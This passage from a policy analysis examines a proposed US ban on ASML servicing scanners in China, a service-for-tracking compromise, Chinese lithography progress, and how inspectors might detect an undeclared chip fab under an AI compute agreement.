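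The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version of the act on 22 April, while the Senate's was still in committee in July, according to TrendForce. Supporters then attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still reported that the act might be delayed because Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad.

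The text released later that day included it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the act but it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. Their report does not mention servicing. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) describes a ban on servicing but relies on a statement by the Senate sponsors, not the negotiated text. As of 9 December the House had not voted.

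### The case for cutting off service

Shrinking China's fleet of chipmaking tools would require cutting off service, since a ban on sales would only stop it from growing. CNAS argues that ASML's immersion scanners need maintenance that only ASML can provide, and that ending it would significantly degrade the fleet in just a year. China also has a limited number of first-rate lithography engineers, who would have less time to develop new scanners if they had to keep old ones running. CNAS adds that suppliers have a legal basis for withdrawing service, because advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired tools in violation of American controls.

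AEI also wants to end servicing, though only for scanners accurate enough to make advanced chips. It warns that the fleet could otherwise keep running indefinitely and undermine every other restriction.

CNAS gives no measurements to support its one-year estimate and cites a single expert for the six-month service interval. A scanner that misses two services may lose accuracy but still be usable. AEI is also more cautious, saying that ASML "often" does the maintenance, which implies that someone else sometimes does it.

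Even rapid decay might not reduce China's output of AI chips for some time, because China could strip some scanners to repair others. If it lost a fixed share of its 350 scanners each year, it could move the rest to the most important production lines. SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2027, 80,000 wafers a month, would need about 40 scanners on the central estimates.

| Share of scanners lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Years until fewer than 40 remain |
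|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 179 | 115 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 175 | 44 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 70 | 3 | 0 | 1.3 |

If half the scanner fleet failed every year, CNAS would be right about the degradation, and China's production of memory, phone processors and car chips would collapse. But SMIC could go on making AI chips for about three years. That estimate is somewhat optimistic for China, because the surviving scanners would become less accurate, AI chips need memory as well as processors, and SMIC's newest process may need twice as many scanners. Other companies would also resist giving up their machines, though a government that owns most of the industry could overrule them.

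### The case for continuing it

@lithos_graphein thinks that if ASML withdrew, a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, could take over servicing 350 scanners and reverse-engineer them part by part. It would also gain access to the data the scanners generate, which ASML has used to improve each new generation. China could then build immersion scanners itself and the export controls would no longer matter, an outcome @lithos_graphein calls irreversible.

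It also argues that there is no hurry. It says Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced fabs. A Chinese newcomer would find it even harder to win customers while ASML's scanners were available, so letting China buy some would keep the newcomer out.

The point about customers is probably the best one in the essay. A fab with working ASML scanners has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic machine or repair firm, and a servicing ban would give every fab in China a reason at once. The argument about reverse engineering is weaker, because Chinese companies already own these scanners and dismantling one would remove 0.3 percent of the fleet. The service contract prevents this only if ASML would notice and punish the owner. AEI also cites reports that Chinese engineers have built their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on ASML's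 older equipment, despite American limits on software that would unlock the machines, so they probably have some of the knowledge already. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the scanner's hidden data would add, and a Chinese company would have to get past the machine's software to read it.

CNAS and @lithos_graphein could both be right, at different times. If ASML stopped servicing its tools in China, Chinese output might fall for several years and then recover without ASML's help.

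ASML's position is close to the essay's. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that he hoped American politicians would come to see the proposal as a bad idea after the midterm elections. By 9 December ASML had publicly opposed the act and was warning of knock-on effects for the whole chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*).

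ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated €5–7 billion but thought that ASML could redirect most of this demand to other countries, ABC News reports. ASML could do this with new scanners, but not with service contracts on machines in Chinese fabs. In JP Morgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion scanners in China, according to Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026). A complete ban would cost it all of that revenue, so the bank presumably expected exemptions or licences.

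The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary given existing rules, and described ASML's machines as one of the few technologies for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on controls through consultation. None of these objections would rule out the Netherlands setting its own conditions on servicing.

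Beijing condemned the plan to attach the act to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). State media have concentrated on the quarrel between allies. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) lists the Dutch and European protests. Beijing's complaints are only weak evidence that withdrawal would not greatly benefit Chinese toolmakers, because governments routinely condemn foreign sanctions, and China could suffer badly in the short term even if it gained later.

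### What happened when service stopped before

Nobody appears to have published measurements of immersion scanners that lost their maker's service. The closest evidence comes from two Chinese memory makers that lost the support of American toolmakers. Fujian Jinhua lost it in late 2018, when its first fab was starting up, and the project stalled within months. YMTC, which makes flash memory, lost it in October 2022, when American companies withdrew their engineers after new export rules. YMTC already had a working process and kept producing. It was still important enough in April 2026 for the amended House bill to name it.

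YMTC's survival does not show that a fab could manage without ASML, because the American companies supplied etching, deposition and inspection tools, which have far more substitutes than ASML's machines. The House committee found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers.

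Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters in 1979 but kept some of them flying for more than 40 years, largely by stripping other F-14s, smuggling parts and making its own. A scanner is harder to keep working because it has to stay accurate to a few nanometres all day. But the F-14s suggest that a determined state can keep a small part of a large fleet running for much longer than the maker expects.

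Some evidence supports the fear that restrictions help Chinese toolmakers. By the House committee's figures, their share of the domestic market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography, while American restrictions were tightening. However, the Chinese government had been subsidising these companies since well before 2020, and the committee argues that the government was already pushing as hard as it could.

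The difference between the two memory makers matters most for covert production. A new secret fab would resemble Jinhua, with no established process to fall back on, so it would be very vulnerable without servicing. A known fab that diverted some of its wafers would be more like YMTC.

### Losing sight of the scanners

Ending service would also end the visits that could confirm where the scanners are. The supplier states would have only the last-known addresses of the 350 scanners. If owners moved 5 percent of the scanners each year, 79 of those addresses would be wrong after five years, and nobody outside China would know which ones. ASML would also lose the information about use that it gets from spare-parts orders, because owners would buy parts from smugglers or Chinese workshops, who would not report to it.

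Supporters of a ban could reply that this visibility into the fleet has achieved little so far. ASML's engineers have visited Chinese fabs for years, and SMIC has still made chips for Huawei. If CNAS is right about how quickly scanners decay, the fleet would produce less under a ban, so supplier states would need less information about it.

A ban on servicing could fail if a Chinese company learned to maintain the scanners within three or four years. The scanners would keep running, but the supplier states would have no engineers inside the fabs and no parts to withhold. They could not easily reverse this, because Chinese fabs would be reluctant to depend on ASML again.

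If an international agreement were reached after such a gap, inspectors would have to establish a new baseline, as in Iran after the cameras were removed. They would also lack years of pulse counts and repair histories that could have helped them estimate how many AI chips China had made before the agreement.

### Service in exchange for tracking

A compromise would be to continue servicing scanners whose owners accept tracking. The House committee proposed tracking new tools, and this would extend tracking to the tools China already has. The licence requirement in the amended House bill would be a suitable legal basis for this, but a flat ban would not.

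Each licence would cover one scanner, identified by serial number, at a declared address. The owner would have to let ASML's engineer check the serial number and read the laser's pulse counter at every visit, and would need permission to move the machine. ASML would send the readings to the Dutch authorities on a fixed schedule. If a scanner disappeared, its owner would lose service for all its other scanners.

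Parts would need their own controls, because a licensed owner could order a laser chamber and pass it to an unlicensed fab. If ASML supplied a new chamber only in exchange for the worn one, its engineer would have to check the old chamber's serial number, because the owner could otherwise hand in one from an unlicensed scanner. The pulse counter would provide another check, since a chamber should wear out after a fairly predictable number of pulses.

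Owners who make ordinary chips would have good reason to accept the scheme. If the owners of 300 scanners accepted and the owners of 50 refused, officials would have a much shorter list to investigate, and only those 50 scanners would deteriorate for lack of service. But 50 scanners would be enough for all of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity in 2027, so the scheme would not usefully limit China's production of AI chips until those scanners began to fail.

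AEI's objection to any continued servicing also still applies, because tracking a scanner does not make it any worse at printing AI chips. Supplier states could reduce this problem by refusing licences to fabs known to make restricted chips, and by allowing other fabs repairs but not upgrades that improve alignment. But Patel and colleagues warn that Chinese fabs are interchangeable, so a licensed fab could take over advanced work from an unlicensed one. Pulse counts would show that the licensed fab was busier, but not what it was printing.

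Beijing might forbid Chinese companies from accepting the conditions, particularly if the readings went to Washington. It could also treat ASML's engineers as spies. The engineers would be safer if they recorded only a few agreed numbers on a service report that the tool's owner also signed. Dutch control of the scheme would also help, and it would address the Netherlands' objection to taking orders from the United States.

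The bargain is most valuable while Chinese fabs still depend on ASML. If losing its service would cripple them, as CNAS believes, they should be willing to give up a good deal of privacy to keep it. Continued service would also let ASML keep its parts, data and customers, which @lithos_graphein wants to protect. Supplier states don't yet know how quickly unserviced scanners decay, but they could find out by first withdrawing service from a few fabs that make restricted chips and watching their output for a year. That would be more cautious than ending service for the whole fleet at once, and they could still widen the ban if the scanners failed quickly.

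The exchange would be easier to arrange under an international agreement, because China would already have accepted inspections. Member states could guarantee parts and service for every declared scanner, including those that make permitted AI chips, and withhold them from undeclared ones. An honest owner would then lose nothing by declaring a machine, and anyone hiding one would have to run it on smuggled or home-made parts. Inspectors would also gain a second source of information to compare with what they find on their own visits, though they should not leave the inspecting to ASML's engineers.

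## Home-built tools and undeclared fabs

ASML's engineers can service and count only the scanners that ASML made. If a Chinese company builds a scanner without telling anyone abroad, inspectors have no delivery record to compare with what they find in the factory. The same is true of Chinese etchers and inspection tools, so a register based on foreign suppliers' records will become less complete as Chinese toolmakers improve. China has about 350 ASML immersion scanners. If its own industry adds 25 by the end of 2027, as planned, such a register would miss about 7 percent of the total. Missing those 25 would barely change an estimate of national capacity, but one of them might be enough for a secret fab.

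### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share was over 40 percent for etching and deposition tools, 25 percent for measuring tools and 18 percent for lithography tools. Most of the lithography machines were for older chips or packaging. These figures probably overstate what a covert producer of AI chips could buy, because they include tools for every generation of chip. Zakaria's estimates for advanced etching and deposition tools were far lower.

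The domestic share will probably keep rising. Since the end of 2025, China has required companies adding fab capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. Between 2022 and 2025, Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, rose from eighth to fifth in the world by sales, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). YMTC got roughly half its equipment from American companies before the 2022 controls. It is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

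The most important change for covert production is in immersion scanners. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them. Potkin (2026), citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna and wrote that its scanners posed no immediate commercial threat.

About five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027 is a small output for what has been called "mass production". DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in late July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Days later, Tom's Hardware reported that the first machines were still due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which would test them before using them for volume production. The scanner reportedly prints 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure and could reach 7 nanometres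 by multi-patterning. Reaching 7 nanometres in practice depends on how accurately the scanner aligns successive patterns, but nobody has published figures for its alignment accuracy or speed. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at suppliers limited production in 2026.

| Tools | What Chinese companies can supply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | About five in 2026, with 20 planned for 2027 | Unproven accuracy, Japanese parts |
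| EUV scanners | One prototype | Optics, power and reliability of the light source |
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% of Chinese purchases in 2025 | Most tools for advanced chips |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% of Chinese purchases in 2025 | Most tools for advanced chips |
| HBM tools | Etchers for the vertical holes, and a bonder | Bonder unproven in mass production |

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

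Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes an EUV prototype that a register of complete scanners would also have missed. Former ASML engineers built it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and finished it in early 2025. The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and research institutes. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team failed to match the size of ASML's scanners and made it many times larger to get more power.

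The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. They also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Nikon declined to comment and Canon said it was unaware of this. About 100 recent graduates take scanner parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and earn a bonus if they succeed.

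The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics, which still needed a lot of work. An institute in Changchun had brought the light into the optical system, but the team struggled to get mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

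No report since then describes a working chip. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that the prototype had not yet exposed a wafer. It also described two Chinese groups working on light sources. One group's laser system converted 3.42 percent of its energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. The other group had reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's sources.

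In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source whose components it said were 90 percent Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it is still three to five years from mass production. Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its controls were futile. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said China had announced an older kind of scanner years ago, but he had yet to hear of a fab using it for mass production.

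A 15-watt light source is far too weak for a commercial fab, but it might be enough for a secret one. ASML's 2019 scanner printed up to 170 wafers an hour with about 250 watts. If speed fell in proportion to power, a 15-watt scanner would print about 10 an hour. With the reliability of ASML's machine and SMIC's estimated yield, it could print the finest layers for about 56,000 Ascend 910Cs a year. China doesn't yet have the optics or the reliability to do this.

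### Fast and slow forecasts

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, sets out the slow case in most detail. It uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese scanners will make chips on a large commercial scale. The global industry took 30 years to go from its first deep ultraviolet research tool in 1988 to 7-nanometre production in 2018. China's main scanner company, SMEE, started in 2002, so the same interval would end in 2032. 7-nanometre production also came 27 years after ASML sold its first deep ultraviolet scanner in 1991. SMEE sold its first in 2011, so that interval would end in 2038. Matching China's newest immersion prototype with ASML's machines of 2007 gives dates in between. Similar calculations for EUV give 2037 to 2044.

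These are rough guides because they rely almost entirely on one company. They may also overestimate the time needed. ASML did not spend all of those 30 years trying to make 7-nanometre chips, since for most of that time its customers had no use for them. AI Futures Project acknowledges that China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip experiments such as ASML's use of xenon before it settled on tin.

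Other forecasters expect faster progress, particularly on immersion scanners. According to TrendForce, the bank UBS thinks China could produce them in high volume within two to five years but probably won't develop EUV tools within a decade. UBS based its optimism partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 38 forecasters put an 80 percent chance on a Chinese company offering an EUV machine for sale before 2033 (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023, *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?*).

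| Forecast | Immersion scanners | EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre production, 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production, 2037–2044 |
| UBS | High-volume production of scanners, 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | No forecast | Working chips by about 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters | No forecast | 80% chance of a machine on the market before 2033 |

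The argument that home-built tools could be developed quickly rests on former ASML staff, stolen designs, second-hand parts and state money, including a $48 billion investment fund with lithography among its targets. AI Futures Project adds that AI could help engineers write scanner software, simulate designs and learn more from each experiment, though they would still have to test physical parts.

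Chinese-made scanners may be delayed because a scanner improves by printing real wafers, and Chinese fabs prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them. That preference would weaken if ASML's servicing ended. Chinese suppliers also have less experience than firms such as Zeiss, and one poor component can delay the whole machine. @lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will make the banned immersion scanners by 2030, and argues that China is wrong to expect the methods that worked for other tools to work for lithography. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* urges caution because earlier rumours of Chinese 5-nanometre capability proved false and SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with ASML scanners.

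The forecasts that China will be slow to compete with ASML are persuasive, but they are less reassuring about covert production, because a state that wanted a few thousand chips could accept a scanner that no commercial fab would buy. If a Chinese immersion scanner ran at a tenth of the central speed estimate for ASML's, needed 116 passes per wafer and had a yield of 10 percent, it could still print enough dice for about 4,100 Ascend 910Cs a year, or 2,500 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a serious violation of the MIRI draft. A scanner that could not align patterns well enough would produce no working dice, so inspectors would want to know its accuracy before its speed.

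### Tracking parts and materials instead

Until China can make every part of a scanner, foreign suppliers can provide evidence about scanners they didn't build. The best parts to track are those that every scanner needs and few companies make.

Projection optics fit this description well. Zeiss makes them for ASML, and Nikon and Canon make their own. According to AI Futures Project, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. The mirrors take months to produce, so a Chinese optics plant could not easily make a large batch in secret.

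Light sources are also good components to track. Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply most of the lasers for immersion scanners, and the German company Trumpf makes the powerful lasers that ASML's EUV machines fire at tin. The chambers in immersion lasers wear out, so a hidden scanner would need replacements for as long as it ran. Precision stages, which carry the wafer under the lens, are harder to track. ASML designs its own stages, but the motors, bearings and position sensors in them resemble those in other precision machines.

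Photoresist for immersion scanners comes mainly from a few Japanese companies. Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Resist usually keeps for less than about a year, so it is hard to stockpile, but a secret fab would not need much. Each coating takes about two millilitres, so the 170 wafers needed for 1,600 H100-equivalents would take about 17 litres at 50 passes each. A scanner working all year would use 2,400 litres. If China's 350 ASML scanners ran at the same rate, they would use 840,000 litres, so the secret scanner could run on 0.3 percent of the legitimate supply. Tracking resist would expose a fab that bought its own, but it would expose one supplied by a declared fab only if inspectors measured the declared fab's consumption.

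Masks have a similar weakness. The blank plates for advanced masks come mainly from Japan, but a covert producer would need only about a hundred of them for one chip design. Specialist gases are even less useful for detection, because China produces many of them and display and solar-cell factories buy some of the same ones. A delivery of chipmaking gases to a site with no declared use for them would be a good lead, but national sales totals would show very little.

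Under export controls, Japan, Germany and the United States could ask their companies to report sales of the key parts and look for unexplained buyers. The Shenzhen prototype shows why they would also need to watch the second-hand market. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found that auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography machines in October 2025.

### When the toolmakers are declared too

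If China joined an international agreement, its toolmakers would have to declare their factories. Inspectors could then treat Aishengna much like ASML, numbering each scanner at final assembly and following it to a declared fab. Aishengna's plan for 2027 amounts to fewer than two scanners a month, so a small resident team could see every one. China would also have to declare the Shenzhen laboratory, which it might well resist because inspectors would see which foreign parts the project had obtained and from whom.

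However, Aishengna could not provide independent evidence as ASML can, because it belongs to the state that inspectors would be checking. Iran's home-made centrifuges presented the same problem. Tracking imported parts would partly solve it. Suppose every Aishengna scanner needed a particular Japanese part, Japan had delivered 25 of them, and Aishengna had declared 20 scanners. Inspectors could ask to see the other five parts. Aishengna could show them if they were spares, but any it couldn't show might be in undeclared scanners.

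This check will become less useful as China replaces foreign parts. SMEE claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But a scanner could have 90 percent Chinese components and still be impossible to build without three foreign ones, which would be the ones to track. If China learned to make those too, inspectors would have to station themselves at the Chinese optics and laser plants and compare the plants' output with the number of finished scanners.

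A state could still build a second, undeclared scanner factory. It would need its own supply of optics, lasers and stages. It would also need experienced engineers, and someone might notice their absence from the declared factory. The state would then need a fab to run the scanners in.

### How conspicuous a secret fab would be

A leading commercial fab is almost impossible to hide. The first three phases of TSMC's Fab 18 in southern Taiwan use more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom, about 22 football pitches, to make just over a million wafers a year. TSMC's first fab in Arizona, originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month, needs around 200 megawatts of power and about 18 million litres of water a day before recycling.

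A covert fab could be far smaller. Scaled down proportionally, a fab with one immersion scanner processing 2,000 wafers a month would need about 4,000 square metres of cleanroom, 20 megawatts of power and 1.8 million litres of water a day. Small fabs are less efficient, so it might need twice as much of each. Even then, its cleanroom would be about the size of a football pitch, and the fab would use as much electricity as a medium-sized data centre.

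Satellites would have the best chance of spotting such a fab during construction. A fab needs a thick foundation to suppress vibration, and later gas tanks, exhaust scrubbers, cooling equipment and a substation. But many factories have some of these features, and China builds a lot of factories. If analysts screened 10,000 new industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent, inspectors would have 100 innocent sites to rule out. The treaties between the United States and Russia or the Soviet Union allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. At 20 a year, clearing the list would take five years, so analysts would first have to shorten it using delivery and power records.

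The obvious way to hide a secret production line from satellites is to put it inside a large legitimate site. A plant making older chips already has cleanrooms, ultrapure water, gas deliveries and engineers in protective suits. An extra 20 megawatts would be a tenth of the Arizona fab's demand, and its owner could attribute the increase to new equipment. A display factory would hide the line almost as well. Before 1991, Iraq similarly ran parts of its secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that inspectors visited. Inspectors of chip plants would need access to every building on a declared site, including those the owner said had nothing to do with chips. Separate electricity meters would help them choose where to look.

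### Informants and challenge inspections

A secret fab may be easier to detect through its people than through its electricity or water use. The Shenzhen project recruited recently retired ASML engineers of Chinese origin with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, and one of its institutes advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Engineers worked under false names with false identity cards, and Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the project's whole purpose, but several people still talked to Reuters.

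The chance of a leak depends heavily on how likely each person is to talk. If a covert fab had 500 staff, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government, the probability of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39 percent a year

With a 0.01 percent chance per person, it would be only 5 percent. Nobody knows the true rate. Splitting staff into teams that don't know what they are building would lower it, while an agreement could raise it by protecting and paying informants and letting inspectors interview engineers in private.

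The nuclear record suggests that such sources would matter more than routine inspections. Baker found that the IAEA was led to undeclared facilities mostly by intelligence tips. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the IAEA's standard agreements, which covered only declared sites.

Many experts think the negotiators of those agreements left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and believed that a complete nuclear fuel cycle would be too difficult for most states to build. An AI agreement that left out undeclared fabs on the grounds that nobody can build a scanner without ASML would rely on much the same assumption. That assumption is reasonable for the next few years, but an agreement might have to last for decades.

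After discovering Iraq's programme, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA inspect almost any location in a country at short notice to resolve a suspicion. No state is known to have built a secret fuel-cycle plant while under the protocol. This is encouraging, but the record is fairly short and would not include an undiscovered plant. Proving that nothing is hidden takes a long time. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol for undeclared material or activities.

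Challenge inspections of this kind would be essential for finding an undeclared fab, but they would have to work without swipe sampling, one of the IAEA's best tools. IAEA inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find microscopic particles of uranium long after a state has removed the equipment. They found such particles at three suspected sites in Iran, which struggled to explain them. Baker points out that chipmaking has no obvious counterpart to airborne traces of uranium. Fabs release fluorinated gases that persist in the atmosphere for centuries, but ordinary chip and display factories release them too, and the gases don't reveal which chips a fab made. Inspectors would therefore have to arrive while the machines were still there. An owner with a day's notice could hide some wafers and masks, but could hardly remove a scanner and a hundred other tools without leaving empty bases,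 pipes and cables behind.

Purchase records can expose a cover story even after the equipment is gone. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Deliveries stopped after Israel bombed the suspected reactor. Inspectors looking for an undeclared fab could compare a building's stated purpose with orders for resist, laser chambers and ultrapure water equipment.

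### The odds of finding one in time

There appears to be no published estimate of the probability of finding an undeclared fab, or of how long it would take. Baker's figure of at least 90 percent concerns a large stock of secret chips and assumes that inspectors can use the main methods, including inspections of data centres, so it does not apply to a single small fab.

Past cases give only a rough idea of the delay. Reuters reported the Shenzhen prototype about six years after the Chinese drive that produced it began, when the machine had existed for most of a year. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile, although the violation may have been impossible to identify until late in the missile's testing.

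A delay of several years might be tolerable for a new fab. Its owner would need perhaps two years to build and equip it, and probably at least two more to get useful yields. If inspectors and intelligence agencies had a 30 percent chance of finding it each year, their chance over those four years would be:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent

This assumes that each year brings an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic because a fab with a good cover story in its first year will probably still have one in its fourth. The owner could also save much of that time by installing a hidden scanner at an established fab, which could produce its first undeclared wafers within months.
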